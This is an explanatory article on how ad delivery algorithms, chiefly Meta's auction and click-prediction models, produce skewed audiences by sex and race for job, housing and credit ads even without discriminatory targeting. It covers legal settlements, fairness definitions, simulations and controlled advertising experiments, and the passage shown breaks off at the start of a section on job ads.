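# Discrimination by ad delivery algorithms when the advertiser excluded no one

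## How an ad aimed at everyone is shown to some

Online platforms such as Facebook let advertisers specify what kinds of people an ad is for, and the platform then chooses which of those people see it. Discrimination in ad delivery occurs when the platform's choice divides users by sex, race or another legally protected trait, although the advertiser didn't ask for this. In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) trace it to the machine learning that platforms use to select ads for each user and set what advertisers pay, and they note that it can occur even when the targeting is entirely neutral. Much of the research concerns Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram and was itself called Facebook until 2021.

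The campaign group Global Witness tested this in the United Kingdom by posting real job ads on Facebook without targeting either sex. Men made up 96% of the people who saw the ad for mechanics and 75% of those who saw the one for pilots. Women made up 95% of those who saw the ad for nursery nurses and 77% of those who saw the one for psychologists.

The make-up of Facebook's British membership can't explain this, since the same pool of users would have to be almost all men for one ad and almost all women for another. Something between the advertiser's settings and the users' screens sorted the audience, but four percentages are not enough to identify it. Researchers call such a difference *skew*. It has to be measured against a stated baseline, such as the users the ad could have reached or the audience of another ad that ran with the same settings.

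Skewed delivery is a concern mainly for *opportunity ads*, meaning ads for housing, work, credit, education or a public service, because people who don't see them can miss a chance. Lawyers often use a slightly narrower label, such as "economic opportunity ads" in Ebadolahi's *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*. A *protected trait* is a characteristic, such as race, sex or age, that the law forbids discriminating on. In the United States, several statutes apply this ban to advertising itself. The American Civil Liberties Union's *Facebook Settles Civil Rights Cases by Making Sweeping Changes* names Title VII of the Civil Rights Act and the Age Discrimination in Employment Act for jobs, the Fair Housing Act for homes and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act for loans. State laws add many more traits. Meta's *Toward fairness in personalized ads* (2023) lists several dozen, compiled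 from major federal and state laws, including personal appearance, smoking and source of income.

### What the advertiser sets and what the platform decides

*Discrimination through optimization* (Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues, 2019) divides the life of an ad into two phases. In the first, the advertiser supplies the content (headline, text, images or video, and a link), chooses an audience (*targeting*), and says how much it will pay and for what. At the time, Facebook offered more than a thousand well-defined attributes for targeting, along with hundreds of thousands of free-form ones. An advertiser could also upload a list of named customers, or ask for a "lookalike" audience of people who resembled those customers.

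The second phase is *delivery*, in which the platform chooses, one ad slot at a time, which users in the targeted group see the ad. The users who fit the targeting are the *eligible audience*, and those who see the ad at least once are the *actual audience*. The actual audience can be much smaller, because the budget usually runs out long before everyone eligible has seen the ad. Some selection is therefore unavoidable, and whether it discriminates depends on the rule the platform uses.

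One of the advertiser's settings, the campaign objective, has a large influence on that rule. Ali and colleagues group objectives into awareness (as many views as possible), consideration (clicks and other engagement) and conversion (sales). In documentation they quote, Facebook promised to show the ad to people in the target audience "who are likely to get you that optimization event". So an employer who leaves the audience open to all adults and picks clicks as the objective has asked Facebook to find the adults likely to click, rather than to show the job to a cross-section of adults. Many employers may not realize that they made this request.

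### The auction

Each time a user scrolls towards a space where an ad could go, Meta's system gathers the ads whose targeting includes that user, narrows them down through ranking stages and enters the remainder in an auction. The highest bid does not necessarily win. The winner is the ad with the greatest *total value*, which Imana and colleagues write as

$$\text{total value} = \text{advertiser bid} \times \text{estimated action rate} + \text{ad quality score}$$

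The bid is what the advertiser will pay for the action it wants, such as a click. The *estimated action rate* is the platform's prediction of how likely this user is to take that action. According to Meta, machine learning models make this prediction from behaviour such as clicking an ad, engaging with a Page or installing an app. Other models produce the quality score from feedback, such as users hiding the ad, and signs of poor quality, such as sensational wording.

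Meta's engineers also give a shorter form of the rule in *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues, 2023), where an ad's total bid is its advertiser bid plus a quality bid. Here, "advertiser bid" means the money value to the advertiser of showing the ad once, presumably the price of a click multiplied by the chance of getting one.

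Suppose an advertiser bids $2 per click for a warehouse job ad, and the ad's quality score adds one cent to its total value. For a user with an estimated 3% chance of clicking, the total value is 2 × 0.03 + 0.01, or 7 cents. For a user with an estimated 1.5% chance, it is 4 cents. If the best rival ad is worth 5 cents in both auctions, the first user sees the job ad and the second does not, even though the second user's estimated chance of clicking is half as high, not zero. The formula doesn't include sex or race, but if the estimates are lower for one group than for another, it can turn a moderate gap in predictions into a wide gap in who sees the job.

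The platform makes these predictions before it has data on how users respond to the ad. AlgorithmWatch, a European non-profit that studies automated systems, writes in its article *Automated discrimination* that Facebook decides who sees an ad as soon as it goes live, probably based on how users reacted to similar ads in the past.

Most advertisers have less control over the "advertiser bid" than the term implies. Under *automatic bidding*, which Imana and colleagues describe as Meta's general practice, the advertiser names a budget and Meta decides how much to bid for each user for the advertiser, so Meta's own models set every quantity in the formula. Meta's *Bidding* covers the strategy, goal, budget and schedule that advertisers can choose, and Ali and colleagues note that advertisers could also cap the bid for a single action. But advertisers do not learn what Meta bid for any one user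 or what that user cost.

Pacing also scales an ad's total value up or down over the life of a campaign. Meta's *A new system to help ensure ads are delivered fairly* (2023) explains that pacing keeps a campaign from spending its whole budget in a few days. Platforms may also disregard an advertiser's bid to reach a user who has just seen that advertiser's ad. Ali and colleagues remark that the platforms document these mechanisms poorly, so the published formula is best read as the core of the rule, which also includes adjustments that outsiders know only in outline.

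In 2019 Facebook's reports to advertisers gave running totals that they could break down by age, gender and location, but not by race. An employer could have learned from its report that nine in ten viewers of its ad were men, but not that nine in ten were white.

### Impressions and reach

An *impression* is one showing of an ad to one user, and each auction the ad wins yields one impression. *Reach* is the number of different users who saw the ad. Impressions can outnumber the users reached because the same user can see an ad many times, and this difference matters when measuring fairness.

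If an ad is shown once each to 500 women and five times each to 100 men, half of its 1,000 impressions go to women, but women make up 83% of the people it reaches. Ali and colleagues used reach throughout their experiments, so their "fraction of men in the audience" is a share of people. The 2022 settlement between Meta and the US Department of Justice uses impressions instead. Imana and colleagues criticize this choice because a platform can even out impressions by showing an ad repeatedly to people who have already seen it. For most opportunity ads, reach seems the better measure of who got the chance, since a person needs to learn of a vacancy only once, although someone who scrolled past the ad the first time might benefit from seeing it again.

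### From targeting to delivery

Public attention first went to what advertisers could do. Ali and colleagues recount that in 2016, reporters at the news organization ProPublica ran housing ads on Facebook that explicitly excluded users with certain "ethnic affinities". Between November 2016 and September 2018, civil rights groups, a labour union, job seekers and consumers filed five lawsuits and charges against Facebook. The ACLU's *Summary of Settlements Between Civil Rights Advocates and Facebook* (2019), a joint statement with Facebook and the other parties, describes what the plaintiffs alleged and what Facebook agreed to in March 2019.

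Their claims correspond roughly to two ideas in US law. *Disparate treatment*, which lawyers often call intentional discrimination, means treating people differently because of a protected trait. A clear example is an employer who uses a menu to keep women or older workers from seeing a job ad, and the plaintiffs objected to the menus that made this possible. *Disparate impact* means that a neutral practice harms a protected group more than others without sufficient justification. The plaintiffs made this kind of argument against narrow geographic targeting, because an ad shown only on a few streets of a segregated city may reach only one race even if the advertiser didn't select for race. They argued similarly against lookalike audiences, since an employer whose staff are mostly men could end up with an audience of people much like them. European law has a similar concept called *indirect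 discrimination*. In October 2025, the French rights watchdog found indirect discrimination in Facebook's handling of job ads, according to Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025).

Writers often refer to the whole group of agreements by the name of the best-known plaintiff, the National Fair Housing Alliance. Facebook promised a separate portal for housing, employment and credit ads. Advertisers there could no longer target by gender, age, "multicultural affinity" or zip code, or by any option that appeared to relate to a protected trait, and every area they selected had to have a radius of at least 15 miles. The lookalike tool would stop using gender, age, religious views, zip codes and membership of Facebook groups. Users would be able to search all current housing ads, including those that had not been delivered to them.

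All of this concerned who was eligible to see an ad. The settlement committed the company only to study its own algorithms with academics and advocates for "the potential for unintended biases". The auction worked as before, but within audiences that advertisers could no longer narrow by sex or age.

Facebook removed the sensitive inputs from its lookalike tool, but an audit by Sapiezynski and colleagues, which Imana and colleagues summarize, still found demographic bias in the audiences the tool built. This was an early sign that removing those inputs might not be enough. Meta later withdrew the tool for housing, employment and credit ads.

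Around the time of the settlement, the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) brought its own complaint, which covered the platform's choices as well as advertisers'. Facebook responded that the agency had "no evidence" that its delivery systems created discrimination. Ali and colleagues set out to provide such evidence and published their experiments that same year. The HUD complaint led to the 2022 settlement. But by January 2023, Meta acknowledged that even without targeting by gender, age or zip code, people's interests and their activity on the service could affect how ads reach different demographic groups.

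### Automated audience selection in 2026

Most of the 2019 limits are still in force. As of May 2026, Meta's *Special Ad Categories* rules require housing, employment and financial ads to include all genders and, except for some European credit ads, ages 18 to 65 and over. They also prohibit targeting by zip code or lookalike audience and limit interest targeting to a list Meta has approved.

The advertiser's remaining choices now bind less firmly. Meta's *Advantage+ audience* describes a setting that enlarges the pool of users "the delivery system can search". When it is on, only location, minimum age, language and the exclusion of listed customers stay fixed. An interest the advertiser selects becomes more like a suggestion. Meta also automatically widens interest and lookalike targeting for many common goals, including clicks. An older version of *Advantage Targeting*, Meta's guide to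 this automation, made an exception for the special ad categories, but the June 2026 version no longer contains it.

On 29 July 2026, Meta extended the default to the interface that agencies' software uses to create ads. Farah and Jain (2026) announced the change in *Introducing Graph API v26.0 and Marketing API v26.0*. Advantage+ audience now turns on automatically for new housing, employment or financial campaigns created this way if their targeting is left open or relaxed. Advertisers with narrower targeting must choose whether to use it, and any advertiser can turn it off.

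An employer in Ohio who uses the default targets a city and the 15 miles around it, and perhaps a language. The delivery algorithm then accounts for almost all of the difference between the adults in that area and the few thousand who see the job ad. A wider pool does not by itself make an audience more lopsided, but if the audience is lopsided, the employer's targeting explains very little of it. The employer can't easily correct the imbalance either, because the rule against excluding women also bars it from aiming a second ad at women, and Meta does not let advertisers in these categories use bid multipliers to bid more for some users than for others.

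## Why a neutral optimizer produces unequal audiences

In *Into the Unknown* (2026), Corpus and Koenecke name three core factors behind skewed delivery. The first, predicted relevance, corresponds to the estimated action rate in the auction formula. The second, competition, is what other advertisers' ads are worth in the same slot. The third, the baseline engagement rate, is how often members of a group actually respond when they see such an ad, whatever the platform predicted.

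A predicted engagement rate can be wrong. It is easy to confuse with the actual rate because a real difference in response normally affects the auction through the prediction.

### One audience, three causes

Suppose an advertiser bids $10 per click for an apprenticeship ad with a quality score of zero, so the ad's total value is the bid multiplied by the estimated action rate. The platform predicts that 2% of men and 1.6% of women will click, which makes the ad worth $0.20 for a man and $0.16 for a woman. If the best rival ad is worth $0.18 in every slot, the apprenticeship ad wins only the auctions for men, so no women see it even though their predicted click rate is only 20% lower.

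Now suppose women and men are equally interested, and the platform correctly predicts that 2% of each group will click, but clothing retailers are bidding for women. The best rival ad is worth $0.21 when the user is a woman and still $0.18 when the user is a man. The apprenticeship ad, worth $0.20 for both, again wins every auction for a man and loses every auction for a woman, this time by one cent. *Algorithmic Bias* (Lambrecht and Tucker, 2018) found that real ads also cost more to show to younger women.

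The table shows three ways the same audience can result. In each case, men click on the ad 2% of the time, the platform predicts this correctly, and the rival ad is worth $0.18 when shown to a man, so every man sees the ad.

| What differs for women | True click rate | Predicted click rate | Value of the ad | Best rival ad | Women who see the ad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The prediction is too low | 2% | 1.6% | $0.16 | $0.18 | None |
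| They respond less often | 1.6% | 1.6% | $0.16 | $0.18 | None |
| Rival ads are worth more | 2% | 2% | $0.20 | $0.21 | None |

The employer's report would look the same in all three cases, but the remedies differ. If the platform underestimates how often women click, correcting the prediction brings women into the audience and also earns the platform more. If women really click less, a more accurate model will still leave them out. If women cost more to reach, better click predictions won't help, and either the advertiser has to pay more to reach them or the platform has to accept a lower price.

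Actual auctions rarely produce a split this absolute, because the best rival's value changes from slot to slot. If it varied evenly between $0.10 and $0.26, the ad with the unequal predictions would win 62.5% of the slots for men and 37.5% for women, which is still a larger gap than the one in the predictions. Total exclusion requires the rival's value to stay between the ad's values for men and for women, but some amplification is common when the highest value takes the whole slot.

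*Individual Fairness in Advertising Auctions through Inverse Proportionality* (2020) assumes that every advertiser's bids are non-discriminatory, so any remaining unfairness must come from the auction. In its example, two users, Alice and Bob, are alike in most respects, yet a highest-bid-wins auction shows them different ads. If fairness means that similar people should have similar chances of seeing an ad, the standard auction formats can't guarantee it.

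### How past clicks shape later predictions

The platform's predictions change as people respond to ads, although the examples so far treat them as fixed. Instagram tells users in *How Instagram ads use machine learning* that its models get better at estimating action rates as more people view an ad, give feedback on it or click through to make a purchase.

The platform's predictions may not improve for the people whose interest it underestimates. For example, women might click on an ad 2% of the time when the platform predicts 1.6%. If the ad then wins no slots for women, the platform gets no evidence that its estimate is too low, while it keeps collecting data about the men who see the ad. In practice, the platform can probably still correct the estimate, but slowly, because the ad reaches some women through cheaper slots and the platform also collects data from other ads.

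*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) simulates this problem with a platform that recommends a single item to users in two groups. The model begins with no useful information, shows the item to anyone whose predicted interest exceeds 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and learns only from those who see it. Average true interest is 0.7 in one group and 0.5 in the other. The prediction error soon approaches zero for the more interested group. It lasts much longer for the other group but eventually disappears, because random variation occasionally lifts some members over the threshold.

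A second simulation in the thesis lets recommendations change what people want. Users become more interested in an item when they see it and less interested when they don't. Two groups that start with average interests of 0.7 and 0.3 drift towards opposite extremes. The model assumes this effect on interest, so the result doesn't prove that job ads work this way. If they do, a mistaken prediction could gradually become true, because people who rarely see openings in a trade would lose interest in it, and the platform would then record a real difference in response.

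Feedback can also remove errors. In another simulation, the platform starts by underestimating one group's interest by 0.2 on average, but it keeps receiving accurate information about what those users like. After 50,000 steps, the underestimate has almost vanished. The effect of feedback therefore depends largely on whether the platform still learns about the people it passes over.

A group's size also matters. *Apparent Algorithmic Discrimination and Real-Time Algorithmic Learning in Digital Search Advertising* (Lambrecht and Tucker, 2020) describes a "cold-start problem", in which an algorithm needs feedback from users before it can tell whether new content engages them. A smaller group supplies less feedback, which alone could lead to uneven outcomes for a minority.

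### Why deleting sex and race leaves proxies

An obvious response is to remove sex and race from the data that the model uses. Computer scientists call this *fairness through unawareness*. Vladimirova, Diemert and Pavone (2024), in *FairJob*, a paper that accompanies a dataset of job ads from the advertising company Criteo, explain with a causal diagram why it isn't enough. Let *A* be the protected trait, *X* everything else the platform knows about a user, and *Ŷ* the prediction. A model that receives *A* can learn the direct path from *A* to *Ŷ*. Deleting *A* closes that path but leaves another one open:

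$$A \rightarrow X \rightarrow \hat{Y}$$

Sex influences which pages people visit and what they click, and the model uses this behavior to make predictions. The visits and clicks act as *proxies*, data that carry information about a trait missing from the model's inputs. Each may reveal little about a person's sex, but a model with hundreds of inputs can combine many weak signals.

Facebook's 2019 settlement made it possible to test this on a working system. *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"* (Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues, 2019) compared the company's ordinary lookalike tool with the version that left out gender, age and other sensitive inputs. The researchers took lists of 10,000 New York voters with a known share of men, gave each list to both tools, and ran the same bland ad for Google Search to the resulting audiences.

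Given a list of only women, Facebook's ordinary tool produced an audience that was 96.1% women, and the version without the sensitive inputs produced one that was 91.2% women. Given a list of only men, the ordinary tool produced an audience that was more than 99% men, and the version without those inputs produced one that was more than 95% men. A list of 18-to-24-year-olds produced an audience with an average age of about 22 with either tool. Removing the inputs reduced the bias a little but left most of it in place. Sapiezynski and colleagues saw this as a natural result of how such systems work, not as a mistake in how Facebook built the tool.

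This experiment concerns targeting, so it doesn't directly measure the model that predicts clicks in the auction. Some evidence closer to the auction comes from Timmaraju and colleagues at Meta, who describe a numerical summary of each user that Meta trains on clicks, leaving out any input that contains or derives from protected traits. They fed this summary to a second model, along with a record of which groups an ad had been under-serving, and the second model learned to adjust bids so that the mix of sexes and estimated races moved closer to a target. It could hardly have done this if the summary contained no information about sex or race.

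### Skew without any prediction error

Proxies may suggest that the trouble lies in bad predictions. *Fairness in Online Ad Delivery* (2024), which Baumann wrote with Piotr Sapiezynski, Christoph Heitz and Anikó Hannák, shows that skew can arise without them. Their model reduces the auction to one decision per slot. If the platform shows the opportunity ad, it earns *α* when the user clicks, which happens with probability *p*. If it doesn't, it earns *β*, the value of the best alternative. A platform that maximizes its earnings therefore shows the ad only when

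$$p > \frac{\beta}{\alpha}$$

In the apprenticeship example, *α* is $10 and *β* is $0.18, so the threshold is 1.8%. The predicted rates of 2% and 1.6% fall on either side of it.

The four researchers simulated 1,000 men and 1,000 women at a time and ran each simulation 30 times. Most simulated users were very unlikely to click, and a few were very likely to. When both sexes had the same click probabilities and the same *β*, the ad reached them equally. Women saw the ad less often when their slots had a higher *β* or when they were less likely to click, and either difference alone was enough. The researchers call the delivery of opportunity ads "inherently unfair", which seems slightly too strong, since skew appears in their model only when the groups differ in some way.

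In this model, the platform uses each user's true click probability, so none of the skew comes from estimation error. The skew would remain even if the platform could predict exactly who would click. Suppose 48 of the 1,000 men and 10 of the 1,000 women would click, and a click is worth more than showing any rival ad. The platform would show the ad only to those 58 people, 83% of whom are men.

Whether this is unfair depends on the definition of fairness. *Statistical parity* requires the same share of each group to see the ad, and the perfect predictor fails this test. *Equality of opportunity* requires the same share of those who would click in each group to see the ad, and the predictor passes because all of them see it. The predictor also satisfies *predictive parity*, which requires those who see the ad to click at the same rate in each group. The 2022 settlement compares the make-up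 of the actual and eligible audiences, so its standard is close to statistical parity.

In the simulations, where the average click probability was 4.8% for men and 0.5% for women, statistical parity cost the platform about 4% of what it would otherwise have earned from the slots in which the ad competed. Predictive parity cost about 0.01%. Statistical parity also widened the gap in click rates between the men and women who saw the ad. But when the groups differed only in the value of rival ads, a rule that satisfied any one of the fairness definitions satisfied them all. Disagreement over which definition to use is therefore partly disagreement about what causes the skew.

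### Levelling down

*Levelling down* means reaching equality by giving the better-served group less without giving the other group more. This can be the most profitable way to comply with a parity rule.

In the earlier example, everyone clicks at 2% and the apprenticeship ad is worth $0.20. If there are equal numbers of men and women, statistical parity requires the platform to show the ad to one woman for every man. When the best rival ad is worth $0.18 for men and $0.21 for women, the platform gains two cents on each man and loses one cent on each woman. It still gains one cent on each pair, so it shows the ad to everyone, and parity helps women without taking the ad away from any men. But if the rival is worth $0.25 for women, the platform loses five cents on each woman and three cents on each pair. It then does best by showing the ad to nobody, so parity takes the opportunity away from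 men without helping women.

In the simulations, too, when competition for women was strong, the optimal rule under parity was to withhold the ad from everyone. This happened once the alternative use of a woman's slot was worth 0.353, with a click worth 0.2 and the alternative use of a man's slot worth 0.03. A man and a woman who were both certain to click would have brought in 0.4, against 0.383 from the alternative uses of their slots, but almost no one in the simulations was that likely to click.

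Baumann and co-authors propose a simple safeguard: require the platform to deliver as many impressions as it would have without the parity rule. In the example with the $0.25 rival, if 1,000 men would have seen the ad, the platform must now show it to 500 men and 500 women. Instead of earning $20 more than it would from the rival ads, the platform earns $15 less. It bears the financial cost, but 500 men miss the ad, and the platform may try to recover its money from advertisers unless regulators stop it. The safeguard addresses a problem that has occurred in practice, since Imana and colleagues later found that ads reached fewer people when Meta applied its own remedy to them.

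The exact figures are less certain than the mechanism. The simulations give every woman's slot the same alternative value, but a real platform could reach parity for less money by finding women whose slots are cheap. The simulations also leave out how advertisers might respond over time.

### Fair parts can make an unfair system

Even if each advertiser behaves fairly, the combined result can be unfair. *Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018) proves this for a system in which several advertisers compete for one slot. It defines fairness between individuals as giving similar probabilities of a good outcome to people who are similar for the purposes of a task, such as filling a job. The similarity measure can depend on the task, since two people might be equally qualified for a job but not equally likely to buy furniture.

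Suppose a jobs advertiser bids on each of two equally qualified people with probability 0.8. A household-goods advertiser bids on one of them with probability 0.7 and on the other with probability 0.2, which is fair by its own measure because the first person is much more likely to buy. When both advertisers bid, household goods wins. Each person sees the job ad only if the jobs advertiser bids *and* the other advertiser doesn't:

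$$0.8 \times (1 - 0.7) = 0.24 \qquad 0.8 \times (1 - 0.2) = 0.64$$

The jobs advertiser treated the two people identically, but one is more than twice as likely as the other to see the job ad. Dwork and Ilvento proved that for any two tasks with non-trivial similarity measures, and any rule for choosing between competing bids, there are advertisers who are fair alone but unfair together. It doesn't follow that every combination is unfair, or that the unfairness is always large.

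In a simulation, 100 students could be invited to either a seminar or a free pizza lunch. The selection rule for each event was fair on its own. When pizza always took priority, the seminar invitations violated the fairness condition for about 20% of pairs of students. Choosing between the events by a coin flip reduced the average violation but produced violations in the invitations to both events.

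Their general solution is to pick one advertiser at random before looking at the user and then apply only that advertiser's fair rule, so the other advertiser can no longer crowd it out. In the student simulation, this cut the benefit from the invitations by about half, which suggests why a platform that earns its money from auctions might not adopt it.

A rule that checks only the totals for men and women can also fail when advertisers compete. Dwork and Ilvento imagine a household-goods advertiser that bids heavily for new mothers. A jobs advertiser sees that it is reaching too few women and raises its bids for women until the totals match. The household-goods advertiser still outbids it for new mothers, so the extra ads go to women without young children, and the audience has the right number of women but almost no new mothers. The jobs advertiser may not be able to detect this, since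 employment data are unlikely to record who is a parent and the law may forbid collecting that information.

### Which cause dominates

These models show that each cause can skew an audience by itself, but not how much each contributes on a particular platform, which depends on the actual predictions, prices and response rates. In the Global Witness results, the nursery-nurse ad went almost entirely to women. Price alone can't explain this, because if slots for women cost more, every ad should shift towards men. Mistaken predictions or real differences in response could each explain it.

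*Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* (Burtch, Moakler and colleagues, 2025), a study mostly by Meta staff, examined 181,890 tests in which Meta randomly divided users between versions of a campaign. In 22% of the comparisons of user characteristics, the audiences differed by more than 0.2 standard deviations. For sex, that is roughly the difference between an audience that is 45% men and one that is 55% men. The versions often differed in their settings as well as their content. In 20 tests with settings matched closely to limit the algorithm's influence, the researchers found no imbalance. Different audiences are therefore common, and an advertiser's settings affect them, but the study doesn't separate the effects of predictions, prices and response rates.

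Unlike outsiders, Meta has records of its predictions and of the bids in each auction. But its click records cover only people who saw the ad, so Meta can't tell from them whether other people would have clicked. To find out, it would have to show the ad to some of those people at random.

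## The first controlled experiments on Facebook's delivery

People outside Meta can't read its click predictions or rerun its auctions, but they can buy ads and see who receives them. Ali and colleagues ran enough variations to trace skew to the delivery phase and separate some of its causes. The six researchers were from Northeastern University, the University of Southern California and Upturn, a public-interest advocacy group. They spent just over $8,500 on hundreds of ads, which Facebook showed millions of times. Their 2019 figures describe Facebook's system as it was then, more than three years before Meta began adjusting delivery to reduce skew.

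### The paired-ad method

In a *paired-ad experiment*, a researcher runs two ads at the same time with the same targeting, budget and bidding, and changes one thing, such as the picture. The researcher compares the two audiences with each other, not with an even split of men and women. If one ad's audience is 60% women, that might only mean that more women were using Facebook that afternoon. But if the other ad, with a different picture, reached an audience that was 40% women, neither the time of day nor the make-up of Facebook's membership can explain the gap.

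Two ads aimed at the same users may bid against each other. To prevent this where it mattered, Ali and colleagues generated 20 non-overlapping lists, each with a million random North American phone numbers, and uploaded them as if they were customer lists. Facebook matched each list to about 220,000 users. Random lists of this size should contain much the same mix of people, so the researchers could aim each ad at a different list and still compare the results. They also repeated some experiments targeting all US adults, to check that the skew wasn't specific to the lists.

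Most of the ads had clicks on a link as their objective and a budget of $20 a day, and the researchers usually stopped them after six hours. While an ad ran, their software checked Facebook every two minutes for the number of different people it had reached, broken down by sex, age or location. Facebook took each user's sex from the user's profile. Up to 1% of viewers had none listed, and the researchers left them out, so the results cover only men and women.

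Even two identical ads would reach slightly different audiences by chance. The researchers therefore calculated a 99% confidence interval for each percentage. For an ad that reached 1,000 people, half of them men, the interval would run from about 46% to 54%. They called a difference between two audiences statistically significant only if chance alone would produce a difference that large less than about 1% of the time.

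### Using region to infer race

Facebook's reports gave viewers' locations but not their race. North Carolina's public voter records contain both, along with names and often phone numbers. The researchers used these records to build audiences that included only white voters from one set of television market areas and only Black voters from another. These areas are groups of counties, and Facebook also used them in its location reports.

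| Audience | Wilmington and Raleigh–Durham | Charlotte, Greensboro, Greenville-Spartanburg and Greenville-New Bern |
|---|---|---|
| A | 400,000 white voters | 400,000 Black voters |
| B | 400,000 Black voters | 400,000 white voters |
| C | 900,002 white voters | 892,097 Black voters |

For ads aimed at audience A, the researchers used the locations Facebook reported to infer race, counting viewers in Raleigh as white and those in Charlotte as Black. About 10% of viewers were outside all these regions, perhaps because they were travelling or had moved, so the researchers couldn't assign them a race. This share was similar whatever the ad was for, so it is unlikely to have created differences between ads. At Facebook's request, the researchers labelled their figures on race as estimates.

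As with sex, the researchers claimed skew only when ads that ran at the same time, with the same target audience, reached different proportions of Black and white voters. An audience that wasn't half white was not enough evidence alone, because the two groups may differ in how many of them use Facebook or at what times of day.

A more serious weakness of audience C, which A and B share when used alone, is that race and region always coincide. Suppose an ad appeals equally to Black and white voters but reaches twice as many people in the Charlotte group of regions as in the Raleigh group. Its viewers would appear to be two-thirds Black with audience A and two-thirds white with audience B. Running the ad to both and combining the results gives the correct even split. The researchers did this for their housing ads, but they ran their job ads only to audience C.

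### Budget

Lambrecht and Tucker had proposed that ads reach fewer women because women cost more to reach. To test this, Ali and colleagues ran the same ad with daily budgets of $1, $2, $5, $10, $20 and $50, using several copies at each level. The audience was more than 55% men at very low budgets and less than 45% men at high budgets. The correlation between budget and the share of men was −0.88 for ads targeted at all US users and −0.73 for ads targeted at the phone-number lists. A correlation of −1 would mean that the share of men fell in a straight line as the budget rose.

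Facebook bids on the advertiser's behalf, so a small budget presumably leads it to buy cheap slots. If slots for men are cheaper, the money runs out before the ad reaches many women. A small charity and a large company could then place the same ad with the same targeting and reach different shares of women, though neither chose to.

The researchers concluded that market effects alone can skew delivery. They showed that the budget alone can skew it, but they couldn't see the price of each ad slot. A small budget may also lead Facebook to favor the people it thinks are most likely to click. If its model predicted more clicks from men for this ad, Facebook could have shown it to men first for that reason. Higher prices for women still seem the more likely explanation, because Lambrecht and Tucker found in their data that younger women cost more to reach.

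This result limits what a platform could achieve by switching off its predictions for job or housing ads. Ali and colleagues list that as a possible remedy, with the ads shown to a random sample of the target audience instead. But they note that delivery can still be skewed without predictions if the ads have to compete on price.

### Pictures and words

In their other experiments, the researchers gave every ad the same budget and changed its content. They began with an ad about bodybuilding and another about cosmetics, both open to all US adults on the phone-number lists. The bodybuilding ad's audience was on average more than 75% men, and the cosmetics ad's was more than 90% women. The researchers chose mostly harmless subjects so that their tests would not keep real opportunities from anyone.

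To find out which part of the ad mattered, Ali and colleagues blanked the picture in both ads and removed the words, leaving a link to bodybuilding.com in one and elle.com in the other. The audiences were then 48% and 40% men. Adding the text or the headline changed the share of men little, but adding the picture changed it to 91% for the bodybuilding ad and 5% for the cosmetics ad. Once the picture was there, the words made no significant further difference.

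The researchers then swapped the two ads' pictures. The bodybuilding ad with the cosmetics picture went mainly to women, while the cosmetics ad with the bodybuilding picture had the most even audience of all. So the words had some effect when they contradicted the picture, though they had done little on their own. The experiments don't show how Facebook combined the words and pictures.

The gap between the ads appeared as soon as delivery began. Fast feedback could have caused this, if a few men clicked on the bodybuilding ad, a few women scrolled past it, and Facebook adjusted. To check, the researchers ran the two original ads for 6 hours and 32 minutes and then swapped their pictures. Within an hour, the audiences had almost reversed. The rates at which men and women clicked did not change significantly, so there was no visible change in behaviour that could have triggered the reversal.

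The steady click rates are limited evidence because they cover only the people Facebook showed the ads to. A system that selects likely clickers might keep the rate steady by changing who sees the ads. A better test needed ads that looked identical to viewers but different to software.

### Images that only software could read

The researchers took ten pictures, five that they expected to interest mostly men and five mostly women, and made a copy of each that was 98% transparent. The pictures included a military scene and a martial arts fight for men and a rose for women, according to The Intercept's April 2019 report on the study. On Facebook, the transparent copies looked like blank white squares, although the files still held the original image data. The researchers first aimed some of these ads at themselves to confirm that the squares looked white on both phones and computers.

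Fully transparent images would have made a cleaner test, but Facebook's software rejected them as duplicates of one another. The researchers also had to give up their usual objective, clicks, because Facebook raised the contrast of the pictures under it until people could see them. Facebook didn't do this under the "reach" objective, which aims for views, so they used that instead.

The researchers ran 25 ads at once: ten with visible pictures, ten with transparent copies of those pictures and five with truly blank images. All had the same headline, text and link. When the ads targeted the phone-number lists, men made up about 43% of the audience for the masculine pictures and 39% for the feminine ones. When the ads targeted all US users, the figures were 58% and 44%. The figures for the blank images fell in between. The transparent copies reached a mix of men and women that was statistically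 indistinguishable from that of the visible originals.

Viewers saw the same white square and the same words whether an ad contained a transparent picture of a fight or of a rose, so they could not have reacted differently to the pictures. Facebook's software must have analysed the image files automatically and used the result to decide who would see each ad. Under the reach objective, it did this even though the advertiser had not asked for people likely to click.

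This rules out viewers' reactions to *these* ads as the source of the gap, but not earlier reactions to other ads, because the software could have learned from how men and women responded to similar pictures. It also doesn't prove that the software labelled any picture as male or female. The software may have recognized an object and matched it to users' interests, which differ between the sexes. The researchers say they don't know how the classifier worked, and that it might have picked up the faint traces of colour left after Facebook placed the picture on a white background.

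The gaps of 4 and 14 percentage points are also far smaller than the 86 points between the bodybuilding and cosmetics pictures. The visible versions had gaps just as small, so making the pictures transparent can't be the reason. The pictures may have been less stereotyped, or predictions may have mattered less under the reach objective. When the objective is clicks, viewers' reactions could still widen a gap that automated analysis started. This experiment couldn't test that, because Facebook made the pictures visible whenever the objective was clicks.

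The gap was 4 points with the smaller audience and 14 with the national one. The researchers had expected a larger gap with the national audience, reasoning that a bigger pool contains more people for whom the algorithm considers the ad highly relevant. The budget effect was also stronger with the national audience. If this pattern holds generally, the targeting limits that Facebook accepted in 2019 gave the delivery algorithm more room to sort people, because they broadened advertisers' audiences.

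### Job ads

Before testing job ads, the researchers tried their method for inferring race on three ads for lists of the previous year's best albums, all targeted at audience C. The ad for a general top 30 reached an audience that was 45% white, compared with 80% for a country music list and 13% for a hip-hop list. Regional taste could explain part of the difference, but probably not a gap of 67 points within one state. The audiences matched familiar racial differences in musical taste, which suggests that the method was picking up race.

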